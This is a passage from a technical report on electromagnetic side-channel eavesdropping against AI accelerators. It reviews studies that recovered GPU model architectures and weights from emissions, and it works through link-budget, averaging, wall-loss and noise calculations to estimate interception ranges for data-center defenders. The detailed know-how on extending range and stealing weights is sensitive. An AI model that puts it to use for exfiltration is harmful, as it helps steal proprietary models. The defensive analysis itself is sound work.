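The same group has since made the method much faster. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues targeted tensor cores, the units that perform most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI models. They modeled the combined power use of the 32 threads that a GPU runs together, instead of treating all but one as noise. With a probe at an Orin Nano's chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network and needed a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer, compared with millions for the earlier attack. By combining several moments at which the GPU used the same weight, they recovered one weight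 from about 10,000 recordings.

These attacks relied on conditions an attacker would not have in a data center. The Orin Nano's chip has no metal lid, so a probe can sit directly above the silicon. On a large graphics card, an attacker would first have to remove the heat sink, which could make the card overheat and shut down. The researchers also set most of the inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time.

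For this reason, Horvath and colleagues also tried an antenna. They recorded emissions from an Nvidia RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, at 25 cm in the open and at 1 m through glass. They tuned to the core clock, even though the memory's signal was much stronger, because they expected the core's signal to depend more closely on the values in the calculation.

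In each of three weight matrices, the researchers assumed they knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. From 1 m away, they made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. This narrows the search a great deal, but an attacker could not tell which of the leading candidates was right.

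Averaging 500 repetitions gives a processing gain of 27 dB, but the result was still uncertain at 1 m. In open air, the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the distance, so the same equipment would need about 200 million recordings at 10 m and 20 billion at 100 m. Making 20 billion recordings would take almost 13 years if the GPU ran the model 50 times a second. A larger antenna would reduce these numbers, but the attacker would also have to work without the seven known weights. Horvath and colleagues calculate that doing so is possible in principle if the attacker can hold part of the input fixed, but a language model's design makes that very difficult. They expect metal shielding to stop the leak at these distances.

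### The measured ranges

The accuracy figures below measure different things, so they show what each team achieved at a given distance but can't be used to rank the methods. In every row except the last, the researchers recorded one machine at a time. The last row is a preliminary trial whose setup the team did not describe.

| Study | Hardware | Distance and obstacle | Information sought | Result | Machines present |
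|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V | Millimeters from the power cable | Architecture | 96.8% of samples correct; 40 of 64 step sequences exact | One |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Probe at the opened device | Weights | Recovered, with known architecture | One |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip | Weights | All 288 in the first layer | One |
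| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 1 m, through glass | One weight in each of three matrices | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th | One |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX 30 and 40 cards | 1 m, open | Architecture | 97.6% of time steps correct | One |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 m, open and through drywall | Architecture | Layers identified by eye; no accuracy figure | One |
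| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | 5 m, open | Architecture | 86.7% of time steps correct | One |
| Zhan and colleagues | GTX 1650 | 6 m, open | Website, from a list of 50 | 93.2% correct | One |
| Zhan and colleagues | RX 580 in a metal case | 6 m, open | Website, from a list of 50 | 78.3% correct | One |
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | 7 m, open | Architecture | 42.3% of time steps correct | One |
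| Xiao and colleagues | Not specified | Over 10 m, parabolic antenna | Architecture | Worked in a preliminary trial; no accuracy figure | Not specified |

### Which conditions helped the eavesdropper

Having only one machine in the room probably helped the most. The only exception in these studies is a side test in which Zhan and colleagues separated the signals of two identical cards, far fewer than the thousands in a hall, from 3 m away.

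The researchers also knew what hardware they were measuring and had trained their software on the same model of card. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on another from the same generation, it labeled 86% to 92% of the time steps correctly on average. When the two cards were from different generations, the average fell to 70.5%, even though the antenna was only 1 m away. Maia and colleagues found that their method did poorly on an old card after training on newer ones, but worked almost as well as usual when they trained it on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer.

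The results depended on software as much as on hardware. When ModelSpy was trained on models running in PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, it correctly labeled only 66.9% of the time steps for models running in TensorFlow, another such library. The website test was even more sensitive to software. A classifier that Zhan and colleagues trained under Linux was right only 4.3% of the time for the same card under Windows.

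A defender should not rely too heavily on these failures. In both cases, training on both kinds of software largely solved the problem. A well-funded adversary could buy the same servers a site uses and train on them in the same way. Custom chips and in-house software would be harder to copy. Unusual architectures might also help the defender, because ModelSpy has trouble with layers whose types or settings were missing from its training data, and a leading AI company's newest design may well contain such layers.

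### Why the ranges could be longer

Small antennas also limited the ranges. Xiao and colleagues wanted equipment that would fit in a 20-liter backpack, so the larger of their main antennas was a flat panel 20 cm across. An adversary who rents a room or parks a van near a site would not face this limit. University budgets and the size of the researchers' offices also restricted what they could try.

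ModelSpy also worked from recordings that averaged only 0.12 seconds, and a data center may run the same model millions of times a day. Extending a 6 m range to 100 m in open air requires improving the signal-to-noise ratio by about 24 dB, which an attacker could get by averaging roughly 280 perfectly aligned repetitions. Aligning them would be difficult because each repetition would be weaker than the noise and users send inputs of different lengths. Still, nobody appears to have tested how much averaging could extend the range at which a model's architecture can be recovered, and a defender who treats 6 m as an upper limit is assuming that it would not help.

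### Applying the results to a dense hall

These experiments provide neither an upper nor a lower bound on the interception range of an AI data center. The server accelerators in a hall differ from consumer cards in their memory, enclosures, and workloads, and the emissions of thousands of nearby accelerators could mask those of any single one.

A large language model usually runs on several accelerators at once, each handling some of the layers or part of every layer, so an eavesdropper who isolated one accelerator's signal would recover only a fragment of the architecture. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the signals, but have not tried it. They recorded signals from a Llama model on a single card and could identify its attention layers, but did not report how accurately ModelSpy would reconstruct the model.

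All the experiments on AI models recorded inference rather than training. Training adds a backward pass, in which the GPU works out how to change each weight, and regular exchanges of data between accelerators. These additions could make the signal harder to interpret, but a training run also repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, which could make it easier. However, the weights change after every step, so an attacker could not recover a particular value by averaging over a long run.

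The results are more directly useful for judging threats inside the building. A range of 6 m falls far short of a fence 100 m away, but it covers the next aisle, the corridor and perhaps the room upstairs. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a maintenance worker and walks past the victim's office. In a shared data center, other tenants may be within 6 m all day, and they have a legitimate reason to bring in racks of electronics.

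## The link equation for a radiated signal

No published experiment shows what a well-equipped eavesdropper could receive at a data center's fence, so a site owner has to calculate it. Radio engineers use a link equation for this. It starts with the strength of the signal near its source, multiplies by whatever helps reception and divides by whatever hinders it. Kuhn wrote a version for eavesdropping in 2005, to work out how strongly a computer could safely emit:

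SNR = (E · G_a · G_p) / (a_d · a_w · E_n · f_r)

In decibels the multiplications become additions:

SNR = E + G_a + G_p − a_d − a_w − E_n − f_r

The values in the table come from Kuhn's own example, in which an eavesdropper tries to read a computer screen.

| Term | Meaning | Kuhn's example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Field strength of the emission at a reference distance, within the receiver's bandwidth | To be found, at 1 m |
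| G_a | Gain of the eavesdropper's antenna | 16 dB |
| G_p | Processing gain | 15 dB, from 32 repetitions |
| a_d | Loss due to distance | 30 dB, at 30 m |
| a_w | Loss in walls | 5 dB |
| E_n | Radio noise at the antenna, within the receiver's bandwidth | 27 dBµV/m in 50 MHz |
| f_r | Noise added by the receiver | 10 dB |

### Kuhn's worked limit

Most of these values favor the eavesdropper. The antenna is a directional array about a meter across, which would fit behind a window or in a van. It collects 16 dB more power from the direction it points in than an antenna that receives equally from all directions. The wall loss is that of one or two ordinary walls, and about nine buildings in ten should weaken the signal more. The noise is the minimum at a quiet rural site.

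Kuhn then required the SNR to stay at or below 0 dB after averaging. People need about 10 dB to read text from a reconstructed screen, and below 0 dB neither a person nor software can recognize it. Rearranging the equation gives the strongest emission that meets this requirement:

E = 0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dBµV/m

The limit is about 112 microvolts per meter, measured 1 m from the screen in a 50 MHz band. In a city, where noise is roughly 10 dB higher, the same limit would protect against an eavesdropper as close as 10 m, instead of 30 m.

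The calculation is meant as an upper bound on the eavesdropper's SNR. It assumes a machine that emits as much as the limit allows, a weak wall and a quiet site, conditions that will rarely occur together. But two of the terms, antenna gain and processing gain, are estimates of what an eavesdropper could achieve. Someone who leased the building across the road could install a much larger antenna than the calculation assumes, and the bound would no longer hold.

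The receiver noise term is also less cautious than it looks, because it makes the equation underestimate range at low frequencies. The equation multiplies the outside noise by the receiver's noise factor, but the powers of independent noise sources add. The two methods agree above roughly 200 MHz, where a simple antenna at a quiet site picks up little more than thermal noise. The conversion formula in *Compromising emanations* (2003), Kuhn's earlier technical report, puts the assumed outside noise at 30 MHz about 17 dB above the thermal level. The receiver would then raise the total by less than 1 dB, whereas the equation adds 10 dB. Correcting this would nearly triple the free-space range at that frequency.

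### Solving for distance

The distance loss in decibels is 20·n·log₁₀(d/d₀), where d₀ is the reference distance and n describes how quickly the field weakens. If SNR_min is the lowest SNR that still allows useful reception, the interception range is

d_max = d₀ · 10^(M/20n)

where M = E + G_a + G_p − a_w − E_n − f_r − SNR_min. M is the margin, the number of decibels the signal can lose to distance before it becomes useless. Improving any term by Δ dB multiplies the range by 10^(Δ/20n).

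In free space n is 1. For offices on a single floor, Kuhn cites a model at 900 MHz in which n is about 1.65, because walls and furniture obstruct the signal. In a corridor n is about 0.9, because the walls guide the wave. An extra 20 dB therefore multiplies the range by 10 in free space, by 4 in the office and by 13 in the corridor. To double the range, an eavesdropper needs an extra 6 dB in free space and 10 dB in the office.

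The office exponent already includes attenuation from the walls, so a defender who uses it should leave out a_w. With that change, Kuhn's example gives a range of about 12 m instead of 30 m.

For the path from a server hall to the fence, assuming a fixed wall loss followed by free space is safer than applying the office exponent to the whole distance. The path crosses a few walls and then open ground, where n is close to 1. At 100 m, the office model predicts a loss of 66 dB and free space only 40 dB. If the hall's walls add 10 dB, the office model overstates the total loss by 16 dB and makes the signal look more than six times weaker than it is.

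### The gap between the security limit and the interference limits

The equation can also give the interception range that the interference limits would permit. The CISPR 22 Class B limit of 30 dBµV/m at 10 m applies to a 120 kHz band. Moving the measurement to 1 m adds 20 dB. Widening the band to 5 MHz adds another 32 dB, because Kuhn assumes that the signal consists of short impulses, whose received strength grows in proportion to bandwidth. The converted limit is 82 dBµV/m, while Kuhn's own limit in the same 5 MHz band is 21 dBµV/m.

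The gap is 61 dB, or a factor of about 1,000 in free-space distance. Kuhn concludes that a compliant device could emit pulses that an eavesdropper might receive kilometers away under ideal conditions. Multiplying 30 m by 1,000 gives 30 km, but hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth would obstruct the signal well before that distance. The gap is 10 dB wider for Class A equipment.

In the slides for the same work, Kuhn compares the limits with a US military interference standard, and also expresses them as radiated power:

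| Limit | Field at 1 m, in 1 MHz | Radiated power, in 50 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| CISPR 22 Class B | 68 dBµV/m | 0.5 mW |
| MIL-STD-461E, mobile Army and Navy equipment | 44 dBµV/m | 2 µW |
| Kuhn's proposal | 7 dBµV/m | 0.3 nW |

The displays that Kuhn eavesdropped on radiated between 10 and 240 nW, far above the proposed limit but at least 2,000 times below the Class B limit. If 0.3 nW corresponds to a range of 30 m, these displays would have ranges of roughly 170 to 850 m under the same assumptions. The interference rules therefore do not rule out interception from kilometers away, though the range for real screens of that period might have been closer to a few hundred meters. Kuhn's demonstrations were at much shorter ranges. In one, an omnidirectional antenna picked up readable text from a laptop 10 m away, through three plasterboard walls.

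Closing the 61 dB gap would take about that much shielding. Kuhn estimates that a shielded room with 60 dB of attenuation would adequately protect Class B equipment against an eavesdropper 30 m away. Protecting it against an eavesdropper right outside the room would take another 40 dB, for a total of 100 dB, which matches the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures. Class A equipment would need 10 dB more in each case.

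### Other estimates of the range

Sekiguchi and Seto (2011) put the interference limits into similar formulas in *Estimation of receivable distance for radiated disturbance containing information signal*. They found that emissions from equipment at the Class B limit could be received from more than "hundreds of meters" away. The distance shrank as the frequency rose, then jumped at 230 MHz, where the limit loosens by 7 dB. In free space, a 7 dB increase multiplies the distance by 2.2.

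Sekiguchi and Seto (2013), in *Study on Maximum Receivable Distance for Radiated Emission of Information Technology Equipment*, derived a general formula for this distance using the sensitivity of a wideband receiver with a given antenna, the CISPR 22 limits and free-space loss. It has the same basic form as Kuhn's equation, solved for distance. For the worst case, they assumed a high-performance commercial receiver and a high-gain log-periodic antenna.

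In *Estimating the eavesdropping distance for radiated emission and conducted emission*, Du and Zhang (2017) used experimental data and allowed for additional losses along the path. They too concluded that equipment can meet the interference rules and still leak information.

Calculating the interception distance from a measurement instead of a legal limit gives a figure for one actual machine rather than for the worst machine the law allows. In *Experimental Estimation of a Potential Eavesdropping Distance for Electromagnetic Emanations*, Bolshakov and Tyulkin measured a monitor with an unshielded cable from 1 m away. They then increased the distance in their calculation, a meter at a time, until no part of the signal exceeded the detection threshold. The last part to fall below the threshold was a harmonic at 486 MHz, at about 58 m.

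That figure depends heavily on the distance model, in which the field falls as the inverse cube of distance very close to the source, as the inverse square out to six wavelengths, and as the inverse of distance beyond that. At 486 MHz, six wavelengths is 3.7 m. If the field had fallen as the inverse of distance from 1 m onward, as in Kuhn's equation, the same measurement would have given about 215 m. The threshold was also for detecting that a signal was present, which requires less signal strength than reading the screen.

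In *Emission Security Limits for Compromising Emanations Using Electromagnetic Emanation Security Channel Analysis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013) measured indoor paths between 200 and 1,000 MHz. They found that the total loss followed a Rician distribution, which is common for radio signals with one dominant path and many reflections. A single range in meters does not show this spread. They also proposed separate limits for repeating and non-repeating signals, since an eavesdropper can average only signals that repeat.

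### Which assumptions fail for accelerators

Kuhn's numbers are for video displays, and the slides list processor boards and individual chips among the open problems. The equation still applies to an accelerator, but several of its values need to change.

The largest change is in the signal's shape. A video cable emits impulses spread over a wide band, while the most promising signals from a GPU are clock lines whose strength varies with the workload. A narrow line does not get stronger when the receiver's bandwidth increases, so the 32 dB correction in the comparison with CISPR 22 does not apply to it. A clock line below 230 MHz that just meets the Class B limit, 50 dBµV/m at 1 m, would fall to an SNR of 0 dB at about 110 m. This assumes Kuhn's antenna, wall, receiver and quiet site, a 1 MHz bandwidth and no averaging.

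Narrowing the receiver's bandwidth to 10 kHz would reduce the noise by 20 dB and extend that distance to 1.1 km. The eavesdropper could then follow only slow changes, up to roughly ten thousand a second, which might reveal when a job starts but not the values inside a calculation. The 1.1 km range is also only for detecting the clock line. If the workload changes the line's strength by only 1%, the part that carries information is 40 dB weaker, and its range is 11 m. E should therefore be the strength of the part that varies with the data, which an interference test does not measure.

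A screen's signal also repeats more predictably than an accelerator's. A screen redraws the same picture 60 to 90 times a second, using timings from a published list, so an eavesdropper has little to guess. An accelerator has no such fixed cycle, and users keep changing its input. Kuhn limited the averaging to 32 frames, reasoning that an eavesdropper who still saw nothing by then would struggle to aim the antenna and tune the receiver. An adversary who had practiced on identical servers might be able to do both without a visible signal. Kuhn also thought that, apart from software designed to leak, other emanations were unlikely to offer much more processing gain than video. That judgment may not hold for a model that performs similar calculations around the clock for months.

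The 0 dB threshold applies only to reading text. An eavesdropper who wants to know only whether a hall is busy can average minutes of signal, and attacks on keys and weights routinely combine thousands of recordings whose useful signal is far below the noise. A defender can account for this averaging with either a larger G_p or a lower SNR_min, but counting it in both would exaggerate the range.

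At the higher frequencies of GPU memory clocks, the greater gain of a dish antenna of fixed size offsets the increase in thermal noise. The noise, expressed as a field strength, rises by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in frequency, and the gain rises at the same rate. At 5 GHz, a dish one meter across has a gain of about 32 dB, compared with 16 dB for Kuhn's array.

Kuhn's noise term comes from outdoor surveys and leaves out noise from the other machines in the hall, which could increase the total greatly.

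### How averaging works and where it stops

When an eavesdropper adds two aligned copies of a signal, the signal voltage doubles and its power quadruples. The noise in the two recordings is independent, so the noise power only doubles. The SNR therefore improves by 3 dB each time the number of copies doubles, or by 10·log₁₀ N dB for N copies.

Kuhn tested this with software that recognized characters from a screen's emissions. With 256 frames averaged, it transcribed a page almost perfectly. With 16 frames, which gives 12 dB less processing gain, most words contained errors, and the software read "The quick brown fox" as "Ihc quick bcown fox". A difference of a few decibels can make a site safe or unsafe, and most of the other terms are uncertain by more than that.

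Range increases slowly with processing gain. An eavesdropper needs 100 times as many repetitions to extend the range tenfold in free space, and about 2,000 times as many in the office model.

These figures assume perfect alignment. For a video signal, Kuhn calculates that the eavesdropper must know the refresh rate to within about one part in 100 million, and the quartz oscillators in graphics cards drift by more than that within seconds. Software can correct for the drift by finding the repetition in the recording, but this gets harder as the signal weakens.

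Accelerators repeat their operations less regularly than a quartz crystal oscillates. Suppose that the start of a repeated operation varies randomly by about a microsecond and the eavesdropper cannot correct for it. Averaging would then weaken features at 100 kHz by less than 2 dB, but features at 500 kHz by more than 40 dB. The eavesdropper might still detect the outline of a layer, but would lose the individual multiplications.

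An eavesdropper who cannot align the waves can still add up their energy, but the gain from N repetitions is only about 5·log₁₀ N dB. Bolshakov and Tyulkin's estimate uses a rule of this kind. They assumed that a picture stayed on the screen for two minutes, or 7,200 frames, which lowered their threshold by 19 dB. Perfectly aligned averaging would have lowered it by 39 dB. Without alignment, a tenfold increase in free-space range takes 10,000 times as many repetitions.

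Memory was a serious constraint in 2005, when oscilloscopes could store 10 to 100 frames, but it hardly matters now. Recording a 50 MHz band for a full day takes about 9 terabytes at one byte per sample, and a running average needs only enough memory for one repetition.

Averaging also requires the repetitions to be the same. If each inference has a different input, averaging keeps what the runs have in common, such as the order of the layers, and blurs what depends on the input. An attacker who wants the weights needs the part that depends on the input, so they have to sort the recordings by input before averaging them. Averaging also doesn't remove interference that repeats in time with the signal, which matters when neighboring accelerators run in lockstep.

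Averaging cannot recover information that the emission never contained. Tanaka, in *Electromagnetic Security*, blurred the text on a screen to reduce its emissions and estimated that about 1.7 bits per pixel still leaked, out of the 8 needed. The picture remained unreadable even after eight frames were combined, which should have supplied more than enough bits. A screen emits mainly where its brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so the rest of the picture was missing from every frame. If some of a model's weights barely affect the current in a chip, averaging could not recover them either.

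Averaging is just as useful to the defender, who can trigger each recording from the machine under test to align them almost perfectly. Kuhn calculates that averaging 1,024 frames of a test picture with 1,024 identical lines would give 60 dB of processing gain, equal to the shielded room's attenuation. A site owner could similarly average recordings of a repetitive test job on an accelerator to find emissions that a spectrum analyzer would miss.

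### How long it would take to leak a model

SNR also limits how quickly information can escape. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives the maximum rate in bits per second:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Tanaka applied this approach to a laptop showing black text on a white background, which amounts to about 29 million bits a second. A probe at the laptop, with a bandwidth of 10 MHz, gave a channel of about 28 million bits a second, and the text was fairly legible without any averaging.

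For a bandwidth of 50 MHz and an SNR of −20 dB, the formula gives 50,000,000 × log₂(1.01), or about 0.72 Mbit/s. Receiving a terabyte at that rate, enough for 500 billion 16-bit weights, would take at least 129 days. The following table assumes that the SNR is 0 dB at 10 m and that the signal weakens beyond that distance as it would in free space.

| Distance | SNR | Maximum rate | Minimum time for a terabyte |
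|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 dB | 50 Mbit/s | 1.9 days |
| 32 m | −10 dB | 6.9 Mbit/s | 13 days |
| 100 m | −20 dB | 0.72 Mbit/s | 129 days |
| 320 m | −30 dB | 72 kbit/s | 3.5 years |
| 1 km | −40 dB | 7.2 kbit/s | 35 years |

This table gives the SNR before averaging. Averaging a hundred repetitions raises the SNR by 20 dB but takes a hundred times as long, so it cannot beat the bound.

A real eavesdropper would do far worse than Shannon's limit, which assumes that the sender encodes the message to suit the channel, with carefully chosen redundancy, as a mobile phone does. An accelerator doesn't encode its emissions. Many weights affect the current at the same moment, and most of the variation in the signal comes from the inputs, memory traffic or timing rather than the weights. Tanaka notes that in ordinary communication the sender sets the power and bandwidth, whereas here the receiver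 has to work with whatever the equipment emits. *Electromagnetic Side Channel Information Leakage Created by Execution of Series of Instructions* (Yilmaz, Prvulovic and Zajić, 2019) presents a way to estimate the capacity of the side channel that a processor's instructions create, accounting for the dependence between instructions. A comparable estimate for a large accelerator would be more informative than Shannon's formula alone.

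The estimate of 129 days, however, is for one 50 MHz channel. An eavesdropper who could separate the signals of ten accelerators, or find ten independent bands, would have ten times the capacity. The eavesdropper may also need much less than a terabyte. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually leaves a model quite usable, and would cut the 129 days to about a month.

A model also helps the eavesdropper by using the same weights for every inference, because later passes can reveal what noise hid in earlier ones. At −20 dB, a single pass lasting a tenth of a second could reveal no more than 72,000 bits, roughly a hundred-millionth of the terabyte. Collecting the whole terabyte at that rate would take at least 129 days, and companies often keep a model in service for longer than that.

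*Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues) relates an attack's chance of success to the minimum number of measurements it needs. With Gaussian noise, one measurement can reveal at most ½·log₂(1 + S/N) bits about a secret. If a single weight's contribution has an SNR of −40 dB, identifying all 16 of its bits takes at least 220,000 measurements, and at ten times the distance in free space it takes at least 22 million. The model reuses its weights, and a busy service could run that many passes in days or weeks, so stealing selected weights is easier to imagine than stealing a whole model. Each time the company updates the weights, the eavesdropper has to start again on those that changed.

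## Loss through the building and noise at the receiver

Kuhn's worked limit assumes that the walls weaken the signal by 5 dB and that the eavesdropper listens from a quiet rural site. These assumptions set two terms in the link equation, and either term could be wrong by 20 dB for a particular hall. A site owner can check both against public data, because radio planners have measured building losses and background noise for decades.

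### Chassis, rack and aisle

A signal leaving an accelerator passes through the server's chassis and then the rack, losing strength in each. A field strength measured outside a closed rack already includes both losses, so subtracting them again would underestimate the interception range. If the defender measured an open board instead, a small allowance for these losses is reasonable, since a metal case only partly contained the signal in the graphics card experiments.

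Many operators close off the aisle between two rows of racks with doors and a roof to keep hot and cold air from mixing. The panels are often clear plastic, which barely affects radio waves. The racks matter more, because an aisle between two metal walls can guide a signal along its length. *Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, gives formulas for this effect in corridors and tunnels. The formulas match measurements from 200 MHz to 12 GHz when the corridor is empty, but not during the day, when passers-by block some of the signal. Data center aisles are empty most of the time, and metal racks should absorb less of the signal than the masonry the formulas assume.

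An aisle with metal sides acts as a waveguide, carrying only waves short enough to fit inside it. For an aisle 2.4 m high, that means frequencies above about 60 MHz. A survey should therefore include the points outside the building where an aisle lines up with a door or an exterior wall.

### What walls absorb

The ITU also publishes the electrical properties of common building materials. For everything except metal, the absorption in decibels per meter is approximately

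A = 1636 · σ / √ε′

where σ is the conductivity in siemens per meter and ε′ is the relative permittivity, a measure of how the material responds to an electric field. For concrete at 1 GHz, σ is 0.0462 and ε′ is 5.24, which gives 33 dB per meter. The table applies this formula, and a similar one for metal, to typical thicknesses. Reflections at the surfaces would add to these figures.

| Material | Thickness | Absorbed at 1 GHz | Absorbed at 5 GHz |
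|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, uncoated | 6 mm | Less than 0.1 dB | 0.1 dB |
| Plasterboard, two sheets | 25 mm in total | 0.2 dB | 1 dB |
| Brick | 100 mm | 2 dB | 2.5 dB |
| Concrete | 200 mm | 7 dB | 23 dB |
| Metal sheet | 0.5 mm | 860 dB | 1,900 dB |

Kuhn cites measured losses of 7 dB through a wall of 200 mm concrete blocks and 3.8 dB through a double plasterboard wall. The concrete block figure matches the calculation at 1 GHz. The plasterboard figure is far more than the plasterboard itself could absorb, so most of the loss presumably comes from studs, wiring and reflections. The calculation can also overestimate the loss. The 15 cm concrete wall in the website experiments weakened GPU signals by 4.3 to 8.6 dB, which fits the calculation at 1 to 2 GHz but is well below the 17 dB it gives at 5 GHz.

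Concrete also attenuates low frequencies very little. Extrapolating the formula to 100 MHz, which is below its measured range, gives a loss of only about 1 dB for 200 mm of concrete. The same wall could therefore hide a memory clock's emissions but let through the lower-frequency harmonics of a voltage regulator.

Loss is greater when the eavesdropper is on another floor. In the 900 MHz office model that Kuhn cites, the extra loss is 9 dB for one floor, 19 dB for two and 24 dB for three. The third floor adds only 5 dB, perhaps because most of the signal is by then traveling by another route, such as a stairwell or out through one window and in through another.

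### Whole buildings

Adding up the losses through each wall on a plan is unreliable, so radio planners also measure whole buildings. Kuhn's figures for VHF, the band from 30 to 300 MHz, come from a 1959 Bell System study and range from 5 to 45 dB. The ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (P.2109, 2023) instead models the loss statistically from about 80 MHz to 100 GHz. Its formula gives the loss that a chosen share of cases will not exceed. The loss is the same whether a signal is entering or leaving the building.

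The model divides buildings into two classes, which the ITU calls thermally efficient and traditional. Thermally efficient buildings have features such as metallized glass, foil-backed panels or thick reinforced concrete. The figures below come from the model's equations for a horizontal path.

| Frequency | Traditional, lowest tenth | Traditional, median | Thermally efficient, lowest tenth | Thermally efficient, median |
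|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 6 dB | 14 dB | 28 dB | 40 dB |
| 1 GHz | 6 dB | 14 dB | 17 dB | 31 dB |
| 5 GHz | 6 dB | 16 dB | 17 dB | 32 dB |

The 10th-percentile loss for traditional buildings is within 1 dB of the value Kuhn chose in 2005 from older and sparser data. For thermally efficient buildings, the 10th-percentile loss is higher than for traditional ones, by 11 dB at 1 GHz and 22 dB at 100 MHz. In free space, this extra loss would shorten the interception range by factors of about 4 and 12, respectively.

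The model has no class for data centers, and it assumes that the indoor equipment is equally likely to be anywhere in the building. An owner might still reasonably want to use the thermally efficient columns, because many halls have few windows and walls of insulated metal panels or thick concrete. But the ITU warns that poor windows can make an otherwise efficient building count as inefficient, and a hall's air intakes and loading doors could have the same effect. The model's loss already includes the path through the interior, so a defender who uses it should not add loss for the hall's inner walls.

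### Openings in a metal shell

Half a millimeter of metal absorbs 860 dB at 1 GHz, yet the median thermally efficient building weakens the signal by only 31 dB. Nearly all of the signal that escapes a metal-clad building must therefore leave through doors, vents, cable entries and seams, so thicker cladding would make no difference at these frequencies.

The length of a narrow gap matters more than its area. Interference engineers use a rule of thumb that a wall gives little protection once a gap in it is half a wavelength long. For shorter gaps, the protection is roughly 20·log₁₀(λ/2L) dB, where L is the gap's length. A 2 m gap down the side of a door reaches half a wavelength at 75 MHz, and a 3 cm gap at a cable entry does so at 5 GHz. A 30 cm gap between two wall panels would leave about 14 dB of protection at 100 MHz and none at 1 GHz.

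Large openings let signals out roughly in proportion to their area. If a metal wall 100 m long and 10 m high has a 10 m² loading door that does not block radio waves, the door makes up 1% of the wall, and a first estimate of the loss is 20 dB. The real loss could be lower, because metal reflects the signal back into the hall instead of absorbing it. The signal keeps reflecting until the equipment or the concrete floor absorbs it, or it leaves through the door. Metal cladding is therefore most useful when the openings are small and something inside absorbs the reflected signal.

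A cable that passes through a hole in the wall can leak more signal than the hole alone, because it can pick up the signal inside and radiate it outside.

### Why to plan on the lowest tenth

A defender has to plan for the best reception an eavesdropper could find, whereas a mobile phone company can design for typical customers and accept poor reception in a few rooms. Kuhn reports that VHF field strength can vary by as much as 20 dB within a meter inside a building, so moving an antenna a short distance can gain more signal than a wall removes. Kuhn therefore considers it imprudent to assume a higher wall loss than the lowest tenth of the measurements. Using the ITU's medians instead would understate the free-space range by a factor of 2.6 to 5.6, depending on frequency and building type.

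Even the loss for the lowest tenth of cases may overstate how well the building protects an AI hall. If thousands of accelerators run copies of the same model, an eavesdropper needs to intercept only the one whose signal escapes most strongly. A hall with 10,000 accelerators has 100 in the worst-placed 1%, and for the lowest 1% of cases the ITU's model gives a loss of only about 1 dB in a traditional building. This comparison overstates the risk, because the model combines differences between buildings with differences inside one. The accelerators next to the loading door should still be estimated separately.

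Lee and colleagues found a Rician distribution indoors, which means that one path dominates. If racks block that path, only reflections remain, and in theory the signal at the best 1% of positions is then about 8 dB above the median. Lee and colleagues proposed two levels of emission limit, depending on the total attenuation and on how confidential the information is. Operators could similarly keep a hall's most sensitive work away from the outer walls.

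An owner protecting a single building can measure its signal loss instead of relying on statistics. The ITU's method compares the median signal just outside the building with the median inside at the same height. Because the loss is the same in both directions, a tester can put a transmitter outside and carry the receiver from rack to rack. A defender should record the strongest readings as well as the median.

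Beyond the outer wall, the signal spreads over open ground, and reflections from the ground make it stronger at some heights and weaker at others. At most, the reflection doubles the field strength, which adds 6 dB and would double the free-space range. An eavesdropper with an adjustable mast could search for a height where the signal is stronger. Trees and neighboring buildings usually weaken the signal, but the data center's owner may not control whether they stay there.

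### Noise outside the fence

The standard reference for background noise is the ITU's *Radio noise* (2024), also known as P.372. It describes man-made noise as a mixture of steady broadband noise, short pulses and single carriers. An eavesdropper can tune away from a carrier and discard a recording spoiled by a pulse, so the broadband part is the one that limits reception. Its median level, in decibels above the thermal noise of a resistor at room temperature, is

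F = c − d · log₁₀ f

where f is the frequency in megahertz and c and d depend on the surroundings. For a city c is 76.8, for a residential area 72.5 and for a rural area 67.2, with d equal to 27.7 in all three. At a quiet rural site, noise from the galaxy takes over at these frequencies, with c equal to 52.0 and d to 23.0.

| Surroundings | 30 MHz | 100 MHz | 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36 dB | 21 dB | 13 dB |
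| Residential | 32 dB | 17 dB | 9 dB |
| Rural | 26 dB | 12 dB | 3 dB |
| Quiet rural (galactic noise) | 18 dB | 6 dB | −1 dB |

City noise is 9.6 dB higher than rural noise at every frequency the formula covers, up to 250 MHz, so Kuhn's figure of roughly 10 dB still holds. At 100 MHz, city noise is about 15 dB higher than noise at a truly quiet site.

These noise levels are medians, but an eavesdropper can wait for a quiet night and choose a quiet street. In a city, noise is 6.7 dB below the median in the quietest tenth of the time and 8.4 dB below it in the quietest tenth of locations. The ITU treats the two variations as independent, so they combine to about 10.7 dB, which is enough to cancel the city's advantage over a typical rural site. A defender who plans on the lowest tenth of wall losses should also plan on the lowest tenth of noise levels.

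The noise data also have gaps. *Gap Analysis of Ambient Electromagnetic Noise Measurements* (2024) discusses biases in the ITU's stored measurements and proposes using them to tune and check a physical model instead. Indoor data are especially scarce. The few indoor measurements the ITU lists, made in Europe between 2005 and 2007, show 14 dB of noise in cities at 210 MHz, slightly more than the outdoor formula gives. Kuhn suggested that a building might screen out some noise if the eavesdropper is inside it too, but electronics inside the building probably replace whatever noise the walls keep out.

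### Where the receiver's own noise takes over

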